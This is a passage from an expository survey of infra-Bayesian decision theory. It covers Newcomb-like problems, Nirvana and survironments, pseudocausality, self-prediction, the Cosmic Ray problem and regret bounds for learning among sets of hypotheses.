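| 0.001 | $99.90 | $98,902 |
| 0 | $100 | No R is enough |

The required reward grows without limit as the predictor improves. An infinite reward is enough for every positive ε but not for ε = 0, because then the agent never collects it.

A much smaller R can still lead the agent to the right policy. In the environment with "always two-box" written into it, an agent that always two-boxes gets $101 when the predictor fills the box by mistake, so any R above $101 breaks the tie in favour of the good policy. But with R = $102 and ε = 0.01, the agent values the good policy at $2.01 and always two-boxing at $2.00. It would choose the good policy if it played, but it would accept a certain $3 instead of playing, although the game is really worth $99.01.

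The same thing happens in *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and takes it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him once they arrive. Appel assumes that the driver is right 99% of the time and assigns a utility of 0 to dying, 0.4 to surviving and paying, and 0.5 to surviving without paying. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

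If Nirvana has a utility of 100, the worst cases match these values. If it has a utility of 1, the worst case for paying is a driver who expects the agent to refuse and leaves it in the desert 99% of the time, so paying is worth only 0.01. The agent still prefers to pay, but the margin is so small that a slight change to the problem could reverse its choice.

### When a false prediction locks the agent out

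Many problems with perfect predictors don't have this difficulty. According to Kosoy and Appel, it arises when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible. In transparent Newcomb, the agent has to leave $1 behind when the box is full, or the box won't be full. The difficulty doesn't arise when the agent makes a bad situation worse to make it impossible.

Gelb has a pair of examples that differ in just this way. Both boxes are transparent, one always holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million or nothing. In the *full-box version*, a perfect predictor fills the second box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, as before. In the *empty-box version*, it leaves the second box empty only if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. These are the true payoffs and the worst cases in Gelb's model, where a refuted prediction counts as the best ordinary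 outcome:

| Policy | Empty-box version: true payoff | Empty-box version: worst case | Full-box version: true payoff | Full-box version: worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

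In the empty-box version, the best policy is to take only the empty box if the box is empty, giving up $1,000, and to take both boxes if it is full. The agent never has to take the empty box, because its willingness to do so guarantees a full one. The model assigns the correct value to every policy in this version. In the full-box version, the model assigns the wrong value to both of the best policies, and an agent that uses it will expect an empty box whatever its policy.

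The two versions differ in whether the agent can refute a false prediction that it will two-box. In the empty-box version, the predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent can refute the prediction by one-boxing. In the full-box version, the same mistake prevents the agent from facing a full box, the only situation in which it could show that it would one-box.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent also makes a sacrifice for a prize, but the coin lands tails half the time whatever Omega predicts, so the agent has an even chance of refuting a false prediction. Kosoy and Appel also count *Death in Damascus* as pseudocausal, where Death predicts which of two cities the agent will flee to and waits there. If Death predicts wrongly, the agent refutes the prediction just by going to the other city.

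### Playing many rounds

Gelb's third version gives the full-box predictor a small flaw, so that it also fills the box with probability ε if the agent would two-box on seeing it full. In a single round, this isn't enough for her model to find the best policy. If the written policy is "always two-box", an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full refutes it with probability ε. This refutation counts as the best ordinary outcome, $1,001,000. An agent that always two-boxes also receives $1,001,000 when the box is full, so the two policies tie.

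Repeating the game breaks the tie. The predictor may expect something different in each round, but one refuted prediction removes the entire history, including the losses from earlier rounds. A predictor that is wrong in every one of n rounds therefore has only a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of avoiding refutation. Here are the worst-case values per round for ε = 0.01, on a scale where $0 is 0 and $1,001,000 is 1:

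| Rounds | One-box only if full | Always two-box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.011 |

As the game gets longer, the value of the good policy approaches its true value of 0.999. In a long game, the worst predictor is wrong in only about 100 rounds, because more errors would reveal it too often to increase the total harm. The harm it can do per round is about 1/(2.7εn), so if the error rate ε is a tenth as large, it takes about ten times as many rounds to reduce the harm to the same level.

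### Gelb's theorem

Gelb proves that repetition works in general under her weaker form of pseudocausality, which requires an optimal policy π* such that every worse policy has some chance of visibly departing from it. The agent faces such a problem in endless rounds, each weighted γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. As γ approaches 1, the best value in the model approaches the best value in the problem, and any family of policies, one for each γ, that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the problem.

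The model can't overrate a policy, because the written policy might be the true one. We still need to show that the model doesn't underrate π* for long.

Suppose the agent follows π* in every round. If a false prediction would make it do worse than the optimum, the agent must have some chance of refuting that prediction. Otherwise everything that could happen would be compatible with π*, and by pseudocausality the result would be optimal. There are only finitely many predictions for one round, so the chance of refuting a harmful one is at least some fixed c > 0. The probability that m harmful predictions all go unrefuted is therefore at most (1 − c)^m, so the predictor can do almost no further harm once m is large. A small number of spoiled rounds has almost no weight when γ is close to 1.

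The perfect full-box version fails the condition for both of its optimal policies. The history "empty box, two-box" is compatible with "one-box only if full", but it comes from always two-boxing, which isn't optimal. The history "empty box, one-box" is compatible with "always one-box", but it comes from one-boxing only if the box is empty, which is the worst policy. The chance of refutation is then 0, however many times the game is repeated.

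Gelb points out that functional decision theory, the theory behind Fiona's answer to XOR blackmail, gives the best answer in all of these problems. She regards the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to it that is defined precisely enough to run as code in a learning agent. Accepting the approximation seems reasonable if real predictors are always a little unreliable, although the agent may need many rounds before the theory gives good advice.

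### Adding deliberate exploration

Making the agent slightly unreliable is one way to repair the construction for a perfect predictor. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent has an intended policy, but a coin occasionally makes it do the opposite. The predictor knows how the coin will land. The environment sends the agent to Nirvana if the agent's *intention* differs from the written policy.

Suppose the agent intends to one-box only if the box is full, but the written policy is "always two-box". When the coin calls for exploration, the predictor expects the agent to do the opposite of two-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box. The coin makes it reach for both boxes, but its intention contradicts the prediction, so the agent goes to Nirvana. Because the false prediction can now be contradicted, an ordinary set of environments can represent the problem.

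In the rounds where the agent explores, a predictor that is right about its intentions leaves the box empty, because the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. With a 1% chance of exploration, its expected payoff falls from $100 to $99. If the reward for refuting the predictor is finite, it would have to exceed $9,801, almost the same as for a predictor with a 1% error rate. Exploration makes the agent unreliable instead of the predictor, and it also requires an environment that can respond to an intention the agent doesn't carry out.

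### Infinitesimal chances

Kosoy and Appel's second repair needs no exploration. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's error rate ε is positive and at most 0.01. In the environment with "always two-box" written into it, the policy of one-boxing only if the box is full has an infinite expected reward for every such ε. At ε = 0, the expected reward drops to $1. If we close the set of environments by adding its limits, we add the ε = 0 environment, and the original problem returns.

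We could instead remove Nirvana first and then close each policy's set separately. The set for "one-box only if full" then contains distributions in which the agent gets $100 with probability 1 − ε and $1 with probability ε. As ε goes to 0, these converge to $100 with certainty, which is the correct result. But the belief still violates pseudocausality, so it doesn't come from a set of environments.

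We need a limit that keeps Nirvana possible as its probability shrinks to 0. A *surmeasure* is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labeled "possible". One with probability 0 can also be labeled "possible", in which case we write its probability as 0⁺ and treat it as infinitesimal. Even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana counts as infinite expected reward. A *survironment* is an environment that can also lead to Nirvana with probability 0⁺.

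In the survironment with "always two-box" written into it, the box is empty with probability 1, but the history "full box, one-box, Nirvana" has probability 0⁺. An agent that would one-box on a full box therefore has infinite expected reward, while one that always two-boxes gets $1. When the set includes survironments for all four policies, the policies' worst-case payoffs are $100, $100, $0 and $1, the same as their true payoffs.

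Theorem 1 justifies this definition of a limit. Kosoy and Appel define a new distance between two surmeasures as the larger of two numbers. One is their ordinary distance, including any difference between their constant payoffs. The other is γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1 and t is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that is possible under one and impossible under the other. Under this distance, measures with a shrinking chance of Nirvana still get close to each other but no longer get close to a measure with no chance of it, so they have no limit among the measures. By the theorem, adding all such missing limits gives exactly the surmeasures, much as adding the missing limits of sequences of fractions gives the real numbers.

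Theorem 3.2 is the counterpart of Theorem 3.1 for acausal rather than pseudocausal hypotheses. An *acausal hypothesis* is any belief function over policies that meets the general requirements for a hypothesis and doesn't involve Nirvana, regardless of how its outcomes depend on the policy. If we add Nirvana and mark every added route to it as possible, we get a *surcausal hypothesis*, which satisfies the causality condition with surmeasures in place of measures. Removing Nirvana gives back exactly the original hypothesis. Proposition 1, which recovers a set of environments from a causal hypothesis, also applies to surcausal hypotheses and gives a set of survironments (with weights and constants where needed).

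So every acausal hypothesis comes from a set of something like environments. But this works only if Nirvana is infinitely good. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth nothing, so survironments don't help in Gelb's model or any other in which Nirvana is only as good as the best ordinary outcome. The label 0⁺ marks an environment as having the wrong policy in it, even when nothing the agent could observe would show this. It doesn't express doubt about the predictor, which is still perfect.

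### Doing without environments

The third option is to use the belief function over policies directly, without representing it as a set of environments. In transparent Newcomb, this function assigns each of the four policies its one certain outcome, and the maximin agent then picks a policy that yields $100. Kosoy and Appel recommend this approach for handling such problems without surmeasures.

Theorem 6 shows that this works for every problem in a large class. It starts with a set S of rules, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history, the latest action and the agent's whole policy. A rule can describe a perfect predictor, an unreliable one, or an ordinary environment that ignores the policy. For each policy, we collect the distributions that the rules in S produce with it, add mixtures, limits and harmless extra members, and put the values on the standard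 scale to get an acausal hypothesis. For every continuous utility function, the policies with the highest lower expectation under this hypothesis are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility over S. The agent therefore chooses the same policies as UDT when S contains one rule, and follows a worst-case version of UDT when S contains several.

The second half of the theorem is easy to believe, because neither the additions nor the rescaling changes how the policies rank. The theorem assumes that the agent already has the correct set of rules, and Kosoy and Appel call this kind of analysis "cheating, in a sense". The theorem shows that their theory can express what UDT recommends in these problems, but not that an agent could discover what kind of predictor it faces.

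In the 2021 reformulation, any mathematically well-behaved model whose hidden state changes in response to the agent's actions produces a pseudocausal belief, apart from rescaling. This holds even if some actions lead to a contradiction and the highest possible reward. To get an arbitrary acausal belief, the hidden state has to include the agent's policy from the start, and choosing a policy has to select the starting states that match it. In transparent Newcomb, we give up the assumption that the policy has its effect only through what the agent does, because the predictor must be able to use the policy before the agent does anything.

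### Predictors that look infinitely far ahead

Theorem 6 requires the rules in S to be *continuous in the policy*, meaning that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. More exactly, for every tolerance δ > 0 there must be a time n such that, if two policies agree up to time n, the probabilities each rule in S gives the present observation under the two policies differ by at most δ. The same n must work for every rule in S, which is automatic if S is finite.

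Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The condition allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in each of the next 100 rounds. Changing the policy for round 1,000,000 then doesn't affect the box until about round 999,900. The condition excludes a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because a policy of two-boxing in even one later round, however distant, would leave the box empty now.

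Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor foresees the first round n in which an agent will two-box and pays the agent 100(1 − 1/n) dollars in advance, or nothing if the agent never two-boxes. Waiting until round 10 earns $90, waiting until round 100 earns $99, and waiting one more round always earns more. As n grows, the policy "two-box first in round n" approaches "never two-box" and its payoff approaches $100, but "never two-box" pays $0, so the payoff is not continuous.

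The predictor that requires one-boxing forever doesn't have this defect, since one-boxing forever is clearly the best response to it, but the condition excludes this predictor anyway. This seems a small loss, because a predictor that looks ahead a million rounds satisfies the condition and rewards the same policy. An agent also could never tell the two predictors apart by committing itself for a limited time.

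### Approximating with a pseudocausal belief

A fourth repair, in Kosoy and Appel's 2021 version, is to replace an acausal hypothesis with a pseudocausal one and check how much the values change. The method allows the predictor to be wrong. For each policy, the new set contains everything that could happen if the agent followed that policy, whatever policy the predictor expected. If the prediction is refuted, the utility is 1, the highest possible.

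This can change the values a great deal. In one example, the Egyptian god Anubis judges a dead agent by what it would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. If Anubis misjudges the agent, a monster devours it, and the agent has almost no chance of reaching the situation where it could prove him wrong. The small chance of a utility of 1 doesn't make up for this loss, though it would if the judgement mattered less or if the agent's ordinary utilities were small compared with 1.

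A single condition covers both cases. For a number x above 0 and at most 1, a crisp hypothesis is *x-pseudocausal* if, for all policies π and π′ and every distribution μ in Θ(π),

probability under μ of histories incompatible with π′ ≥ x × distance from μ to Θ(π′).

The distance between two distributions here is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member. The left side is the chance that an agent following π′ refutes the prediction that it follows π. The distance on the right side measures how much the false prediction changes what happens. If the condition holds and no ordinary utility is above x, the approximation gives every policy the same value as the original hypothesis.

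In transparent Newcomb with an error rate of ε, for ε up to 1/2, suppose the predictor expects the agent to always two-box, but the agent one-boxes only if the box is full. The agent then refutes the prediction with probability ε, and the distance is 1 − ε. The condition therefore requires x ≤ ε/(1 − ε), and no other pair of policies requires a smaller x. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 1/99, so refuting the predictor must be worth at least 99 times the largest ordinary payoff of $101, or $9,999. This is slightly more than the $9,802 found earlier because it works however payoffs between $0 and $101 are assigned to the histories. With a perfect predictor, the chance of refutation is 0 and the distance is 1, so no positive x satisfies the condition.

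## What the agent assumes about itself

An agent that believes it is in one of a set of ordinary environments also makes assumptions about itself. It assumes that it is outside the environment and that the environment has no access to its policy, so the world may depend on what the agent does but never on what it would have done in other circumstances. The set of environments also doesn't predict the agent's actions.

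Writing policies into the environments makes the set a list of every policy the agent might have, one per environment, with no probabilities assigned. Kosoy describes this list as uncertainty about the predictor. She told AXRP that a standard hypothesis in reinforcement learning can't state directly that something will predict what the agent does. The agent can only allow for the predictor predicting any policy, with Knightian uncertainty about which. But if the prediction is correct, uncertainty about it is also uncertainty about the agent's own policy.

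This uncertainty would be hard to replace with a definite prediction, because an agent that could work out the prediction could act against it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) considers the more general claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent doesn't choose at random.

### Can an agent predict its own choice?

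Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a person deciding what to do can't have degrees of belief about which option they will choose while treating the options as open, though an observer can. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. A weaker version of the thesis says only that the person can't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1.

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) examines two arguments for the strong version. The first assumes that a degree of belief is a betting rate. Suppose an agent values a draw from urn II 10 cents more than a draw from urn I. It would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it chooses urn I, because it could then make that choice and collect the dollar, giving up only the 10 cents. It would pay up to $1 for the same ticket on urn II. Read as probabilities, these prices are 0.9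 and 1, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive options can't add up to more than 1. The prices depend on what the agent can gain by changing its choice, so they don't measure how likely it thinks each choice is.

According to the second argument, such probabilities would be useless anyway. The agent chooses between the urns by comparing what it expects from each, and it doesn't use the probability of its picking either one.

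Rabinowicz finds the case for the thesis unconvincing, and Levi defended it against him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce traces Levi's arguments to a flawed model of how to measure belief. He agrees that beliefs about our own acts don't help to justify those acts, but thinks that no plausible account of human agency and freedom can do without such beliefs. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities about our own acts. According to Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, Hájek also thinks that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has absurd consequences.

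The tickets seem to show only that betting on a choice can change it. A runner who bets on herself may run harder as a result, but she could still have had an opinion about her chances before anyone offered the bet. Part of the dispute may therefore be about what "degree of belief" means. The thesis is hard to deny if the term means a betting rate, but implausible if it means whatever state makes someone expect one thing more than another.

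An infra-Bayesian agent comes close to Levi's position. It can have a set of probabilities for each of its options instead of a single one, and this set usually has to run from near 0 to near 1. Contrary to the second argument, the agent can choose wrongly if the set is too narrow.

### First-person and third-person beliefs

*The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, Kosoy and Appel's 2021 reformulation, classifies hypotheses in two ways. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's behaviour as an input and returns what happens. A *third-person* hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent, and has no such input. Either kind can be *static*, covering complete histories at once, or *dynamic*, specifying a starting state and a rule for what happens next.

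| | First-person | Third-person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | For each policy, a set of distributions over histories | One set of distributions over complete histories of the world |
| Dynamic | Beliefs about the starting state, and a rule that takes a state and an action and gives the next observation and state | Beliefs about the starting state, and a rule that takes a state and gives the next one |

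A belief function over policies is first-person and static, whereas the laws of physics and beliefs about how the universe began would together be third-person and dynamic.

The agent turns a static first-person belief into a third-person one by combining it with total uncertainty about which policy it will follow. To convert back, it takes each policy in turn, updates on "this policy was played", and reads off the actions and observations. A dynamic belief becomes static if we apply its rule repeatedly. Turning a static belief into a dynamic one is harder, and Kosoy and Appel admit to cheating a little. They put the whole future into the starting state as a *destiny*, a complete sequence of actions and observations, which the rule then reveals one step at a time.

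What a state contains determines which kind of belief we get:

| Belief | State | Effect of the agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | A deterministic environment, with a fixed response to every action in every history | Each action picks out a response |
| Pseudocausal | A destiny | An action either continues the destiny or contradicts it |
| Acausal | A destiny with a policy attached | The policy also contradicts every state that has a different policy attached |

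Kosoy and Appel prove that each type of state can encode every belief in its row. Conversely, a third-person belief over these states gives a belief in that row if translating it into the first person and back leaves it unchanged. In the acausal case, the third-person belief must therefore specify what happens under each policy but leave completely open which policy the agent follows.

Transparent Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor shows why the acausal case needs the extra label. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full can't contradict the destiny "empty box, two-box, $1". But its policy contradicts the label "always two-box", so a state with that label no longer matters.

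### Updating on one's own policy

The infra-Bayesian update described earlier keeps the payoffs from branches that the evidence has excluded, because the agent's plan could have led to them. Updating on a policy is different. Histories that the policy could never produce aren't branches of the agent's plan, so the payoffs in them shouldn't count. Kosoy and Appel instead give each of these histories the highest possible utility, which we can set to 1. For a third-person belief C about destinies, the value of a policy π is the smallest value, over all μ in C, of

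(expected utility under μ from histories compatible with π) + (probability under μ of all other histories).

Giving a value of 0 to histories in which the agent doesn't follow the policy makes the agent rely on the wrong members of its set. Suppose the policy has a probability of 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under another, and the expected utility of following it is 0.5 under both. If the other histories have a value of 0, the two totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the minimum comes from the distribution under which the policy is unlikely. If they have a value of 1, the totals are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the minimum comes from the distribution under which the policy is likely.

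Another, more principled reason is that once the agent has settled on a policy, a history that conflicts with it is a contradiction. No distribution describes what happens in a contradiction, so the set of distributions is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, because the set contains nothing that could lower it. If no utility can exceed 1, the minimum is 1 instead. Kosoy and Appel prove that leaving compatible histories unchanged and replacing all others with this contradiction gives exactly the formula above.

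Nirvana, the imaginary reward for acting against a written policy, comes from giving contradictions the highest utility. In Newcomb's problem, let the third-person belief include two certain destinies, "one-box, $1,000,000" and "two-box, $1,000", on a scale where $1,001,000 has a utility of 1. If the agent updates on one-boxing, the first destiny is worth 0.999 and the second becomes a contradiction worth 1. If it updates on two-boxing, the first becomes a contradiction worth 1 and the second is worth 0.001. The minimum is 0.999 for one-boxing and 0.001 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. We don't have to add a separate reward for proving the predictor wrong.

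We can also turn the contradiction back into an ordinary state that the agent enters when it takes an action its destiny rules out, and assign that state a value of 1. Every action then has a definite result again, so a pseudocausal belief becomes causal and the value of every policy stays the same.

### The Cosmic Ray problem

Updating on an action can go badly wrong when the agent is too sure of what it will do. Suppose an agent can go left, for a utility of 0.4, or right, for a utility of 0.5. There is a small chance that cosmic rays flip its action and corrupt its later decisions, which results in a utility of 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and it thinks that if it goes right, cosmic rays will almost certainly be the reason.

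An evidential agent that predicts it will go left takes going right as a sign of a malfunction, so it goes left. This makes its prediction come true, even though nothing was wrong with going right.

Kosoy and Appel describe the agent's belief in three ways. In the first, it has a single distribution that assigns probability 0.999 to going left without rays and 0.001 to going right with them. In the second, it has a set of two distributions, one that assigns probability 1 to going left without rays and another that assigns probability 1 to going right with them. In the third, each distribution in the set represents an intention, which the rays reverse with probability 0.001.

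| Belief | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One distribution, nearly certain of left | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Left without rays, or right with rays | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Intends left or intends right, with a 0.001 chance of reversal | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

The agent with a single distribution goes right, but for a bad reason. It values going right at 0.999 only because it was almost sure it wouldn't go right, so nearly all of the value comes from the contradiction. By the same reasoning, an agent that was sure it would never launch a nuclear weapon would have a reason to launch one.

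The agent with the second belief goes left, which makes sense because in this version going right always comes with cosmic rays. The third belief fits the original story best. If the agent goes right, the distribution in which it intended to go left is worth 0.999, and the one in which it intended to go right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005. The minimum is 0.5005, so the agent evaluates going right as something it would do on purpose.

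Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent should be radically uncertain about its own choice. For each option, some distribution in its set should make that option likely, because the agent uses that distribution to judge that option's consequences. They compare the agent to an adversary of its own predictions. It can look at what its beliefs predict and then compute more before it acts, so its beliefs should treat its choices as unpredictable.

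An evidential agent that assigned probabilities to the two intentions in the third belief, instead of using a set, would also go right unless it was more than about 99.6% sure that it would intend to go left. The problem comes from confidence about the choice. With two options, an agent can avoid it by giving them equal probabilities. But over an endless future the agent has uncountably many policies, and a single distribution can give positive probability to only countably many of them. If the agent updated on any other policy, the result would be a contradiction, and the policy would get the highest possible value whatever its consequences. A set of distributions doesn't have this limitation.

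The update has its own drawback. Suppose that under one distribution the agent is certain to follow a policy, with an expected utility of 0.8. Under another, the agent has only a 0.3 probability of following the policy, with an expected utility of 0.1 if it does. The second distribution gives the policy a value of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. This is lower than 0.8, so the policy's value is set by a distribution under which the agent is unlikely to follow it. That value is also far above the expected utility of 0.1 under the same distribution if the agent does follow the policy.

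Assigning probabilities to several hypotheses limits the damage if one of them is too confident. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 gives the agent no chance of launching the weapon, while the others give launching a positive probability and an expected utility of 0. Launching is then worth at most 0.1. This limit holds only if contradicting a hypothesis has a finite value. With an infinite value, one confident hypothesis would make launching infinitely good. Using an infinite value also fails on the third belief in the table, because neither distribution makes going left or going right certain. Both actions would have infinite value, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

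### Describing oneself to a perfect predictor

In acausal problems such as transparent Newcomb, the agent must choose how to describe itself. It can still treat itself as being in one of a set of environments if the set includes survironments, in which the agent has an infinitesimal chance of surprising the predictor. Or it can stop describing itself as inside an environment and work directly with what would happen under each policy.

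The first option preserves a familiar picture, but it strangely requires the agent to represent a predictor that is never wrong by listing many worlds in which the predictor is wrong about it. The agent must then rely on an infinitely good but infinitely unlikely event to keep those worlds from affecting its choice.

Under the second option, the agent's policy is a fact that was true all along, and other things in the world may depend on it. The agent can still be part of the world. In the third-person version, states contain both the agent's policy and everything that will happen to the agent, which gives the agent more of a place in the world than an ordinary environment does. The second option seems the better description because it doesn't require any worlds that the problem rules out, but it doesn't explain how the predictor came to know the policy.

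Someone might also argue that an agent need not do well in such problems. Anyone can invent a problem in which a particular type of agent does badly, so decision theorists have looked for a condition that separates fair problems from unfair ones. Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality could be seen as such a condition. Defenders of causal decision theory have also appealed to fairness to excuse its losses in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that there should be some fairness condition, but it doesn't justify two-boxing.

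Transparent Newcomb is a borderline case of a fair problem. It violates pseudocausality, since an agent that never sees a full box still loses money because of what it would do if it saw one. But the predictor treats all agents with the same policy alike, however they arrived at it. Whether the problem is fair depends on whether we can hold an agent responsible for a disposition it never gets to act on.

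### Randomness that the environment can influence

Policies are deterministic and any coin counts as part of the environment, so the agent's beliefs about a coin are part of its beliefs about the world.

In Death in Damascus, the value of randomizing depends on whether Death can foresee the result. Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and the agent can give up 0.1 to let a fair coin choose which city it flees to. If Death can't foresee the toss, the agent survives half the time, so using the coin has an expected utility of 0.4. If Death foresees the toss with probability r, the agent survives with probability (1 − r)/2, and the coin is worth using only if r is below 0.8. An agent whose set includes environments with r = 1 won't use the coin, because in the worst case it would give up 0.1 and still die.

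An agent with a built-in private source of randomness could never doubt that its coin toss is hidden from Death. Treating the coin as part of the environment makes the theory more general because it allows this doubt, and an agent that trusts its coin can still leave out the environments in which Death foresees the toss. The same approach works for accidents inside the agent. In the Cosmic Ray problem, the agent's intention is part of its policy, and the particle that reverses it is part of the environment.

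### Probability or degree of care?

When a belief isn't crisp, Kosoy and Appel read an environment's weight either as the probability that the environment exists or as how much the agent cares about it.

The first reading works well for some updated beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, each environment keeps a weight of 1/2 after tails, and this weight is the prior probability of tails. Even here, each weight is a probability only on the assumption that its own environment describes the world correctly. The weights therefore aren't shares of a total, and a third environment could also have a weight of 1/2.

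The reading fails when a weight exceeds 1, because a probability can't. In the version of Ellsberg's urn where a yellow ball pays 50 cents, rescaling the updated values to the standard scale raises the weight of the distribution with no yellow balls from 1 to 1.5. But the agent makes the same choices before and after the rescaling, so the absolute size of a weight is only a convention, like the unit of utility.

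Degree of care has no upper limit, so the second reading covers every case. But it blurs the line between belief and desire. The agent that put a weight of 1 on heads and 3 on tails bet half of its 50 cents on heads. An agent with an ordinary credal set would make the same bet if money were worth three times as much to it after tails. We couldn't tell from any choice between bets on the coin whether the factor of 3 belongs in the agent's beliefs or its values. It seems best to use the probability reading when we know that a weight came from updating an ordinary credal set and nobody has rescaled it, and to treat other weights as part of how the agent ranks its options.

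### What the theory takes for granted

The agent always remembers its history. This excludes the *absent-minded driver*, who has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember at an exit whether it is the first. Suppose the driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for passing both. A policy in Kosoy and Appel's sense could give a different action for each exit and earn 4. The driver can't follow such a policy, because both exits look the same. Without randomizing, the driver can get at most 1. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Kosoy and Appel haven't fitted this problem into their theory.

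To update correctly, the agent also has to know what it would have done in histories that never happened. If it acts ten times and sees one of two observations after each action, its policy has to cover 1,023 situations, and the constant payoffs may depend on what it would do in any of them. Kosoy and Appel concede that real agents don't know this much about themselves, and intend the requirement only as a theoretical ideal.

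The theory also assumes that the agent never dies and that a fixed boundary separates it from everything else. Even the third-person beliefs describe the world through the agent's own policy, actions and observations. Such an agent can't represent a world in which something damages its memory, and it has no natural way to care about what happens after its death.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Their agent has a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, and it finds itself by looking for places where the world runs its source code. Kosoy gave Filan an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose the agent's program would raise either the left or the right hand on seeing a red room. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand the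 program chose, then the world is running the program with a red room as its input, so the agent should expect to see one. The agent also takes responsibility only for choices that follow from real memories, not for the choices of copies that somebody has given false memories. The original version always had to allow that all programs might be running, so a pessimistic agent would see no benefit in preventing a computation it considers bad, such as a simulation of someone suffering. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict between this feature and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) proposes new definitions that remove the requirement.

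## Learning which set is true

In the earlier examples, someone told the agent that urn I held at most 25 red balls. More often, an agent has several such claims and has to act to find out which of them it can rely on. Each claim is then a hypothesis in the form of a set of probabilities or environments.

Suppose an agent repeatedly draws a ball from urn X or urn Y and gets $1 if it is red. Before every draw, somebody refills both urns with 100 balls, in any way that respects two fixed minimums for red balls. The agent considers two hypotheses about these minimums:

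| Hypothesis | Red balls in X | Red balls in Y | Best guaranteed reward per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | At least 30 | At least 40 | 40 cents, from Y |
| High | At least 60 | At least 40 | 60 cents, from X |

If the agent pooled the two hypotheses into one set, it would draw from Y forever. Every draw from X might cost it 10 cents under "low", and a maximin agent would not risk that loss for a gain under "high". To learn which hypothesis is true, it has to keep them separate and consider how well it does under each.

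### Regret against a guarantee

The usual measure of learning is *regret*. For a set-valued hypothesis, regret over T rounds is

T × V − (expected total reward),

where V is the highest lower expectation of any action under the true hypothesis. This compares the agent with someone who knows the hypothesis but not what the refiller will do within its limits. (The minimax regret rule uses the word differently, for a comparison between options under the same distribution.)

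If "high" is true and the agent always draws from Y, the refiller can keep Y at 40 red balls, so the agent's regret may be 20 cents per draw. If "low" is true and the refiller puts 80 red balls in Y each time, the same agent's regret is −40 cents per draw. An agent has low regret under a hypothesis only if its regret is low for everything the refiller might do.

The agent doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis. If "high" is true but Y always happens to hold 60 red balls, the agent can stay with Y and lose nothing. Several hypotheses can also be true at once, since an urn with at least 60 red balls also has at least 30. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. Such an agent assumes the worst only about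 what all the true hypotheses leave open.

A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, objects that hindsight isn't defined here, because the adversary chooses an outcome only for the action the agent took. Appel and Kosoy also cite a family of problems with many steps per episode in which the stricter standard is unattainable, because regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

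### When a class of hypotheses is learnable

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some family of policies, one for each time horizon T, makes the average regret per round go to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as T grows. Gelb uses a discount factor that approaches 1 instead of a growing horizon, as in her theorem on repeated Newcomb-like problems. Appel and Kosoy require total regret to grow no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1.

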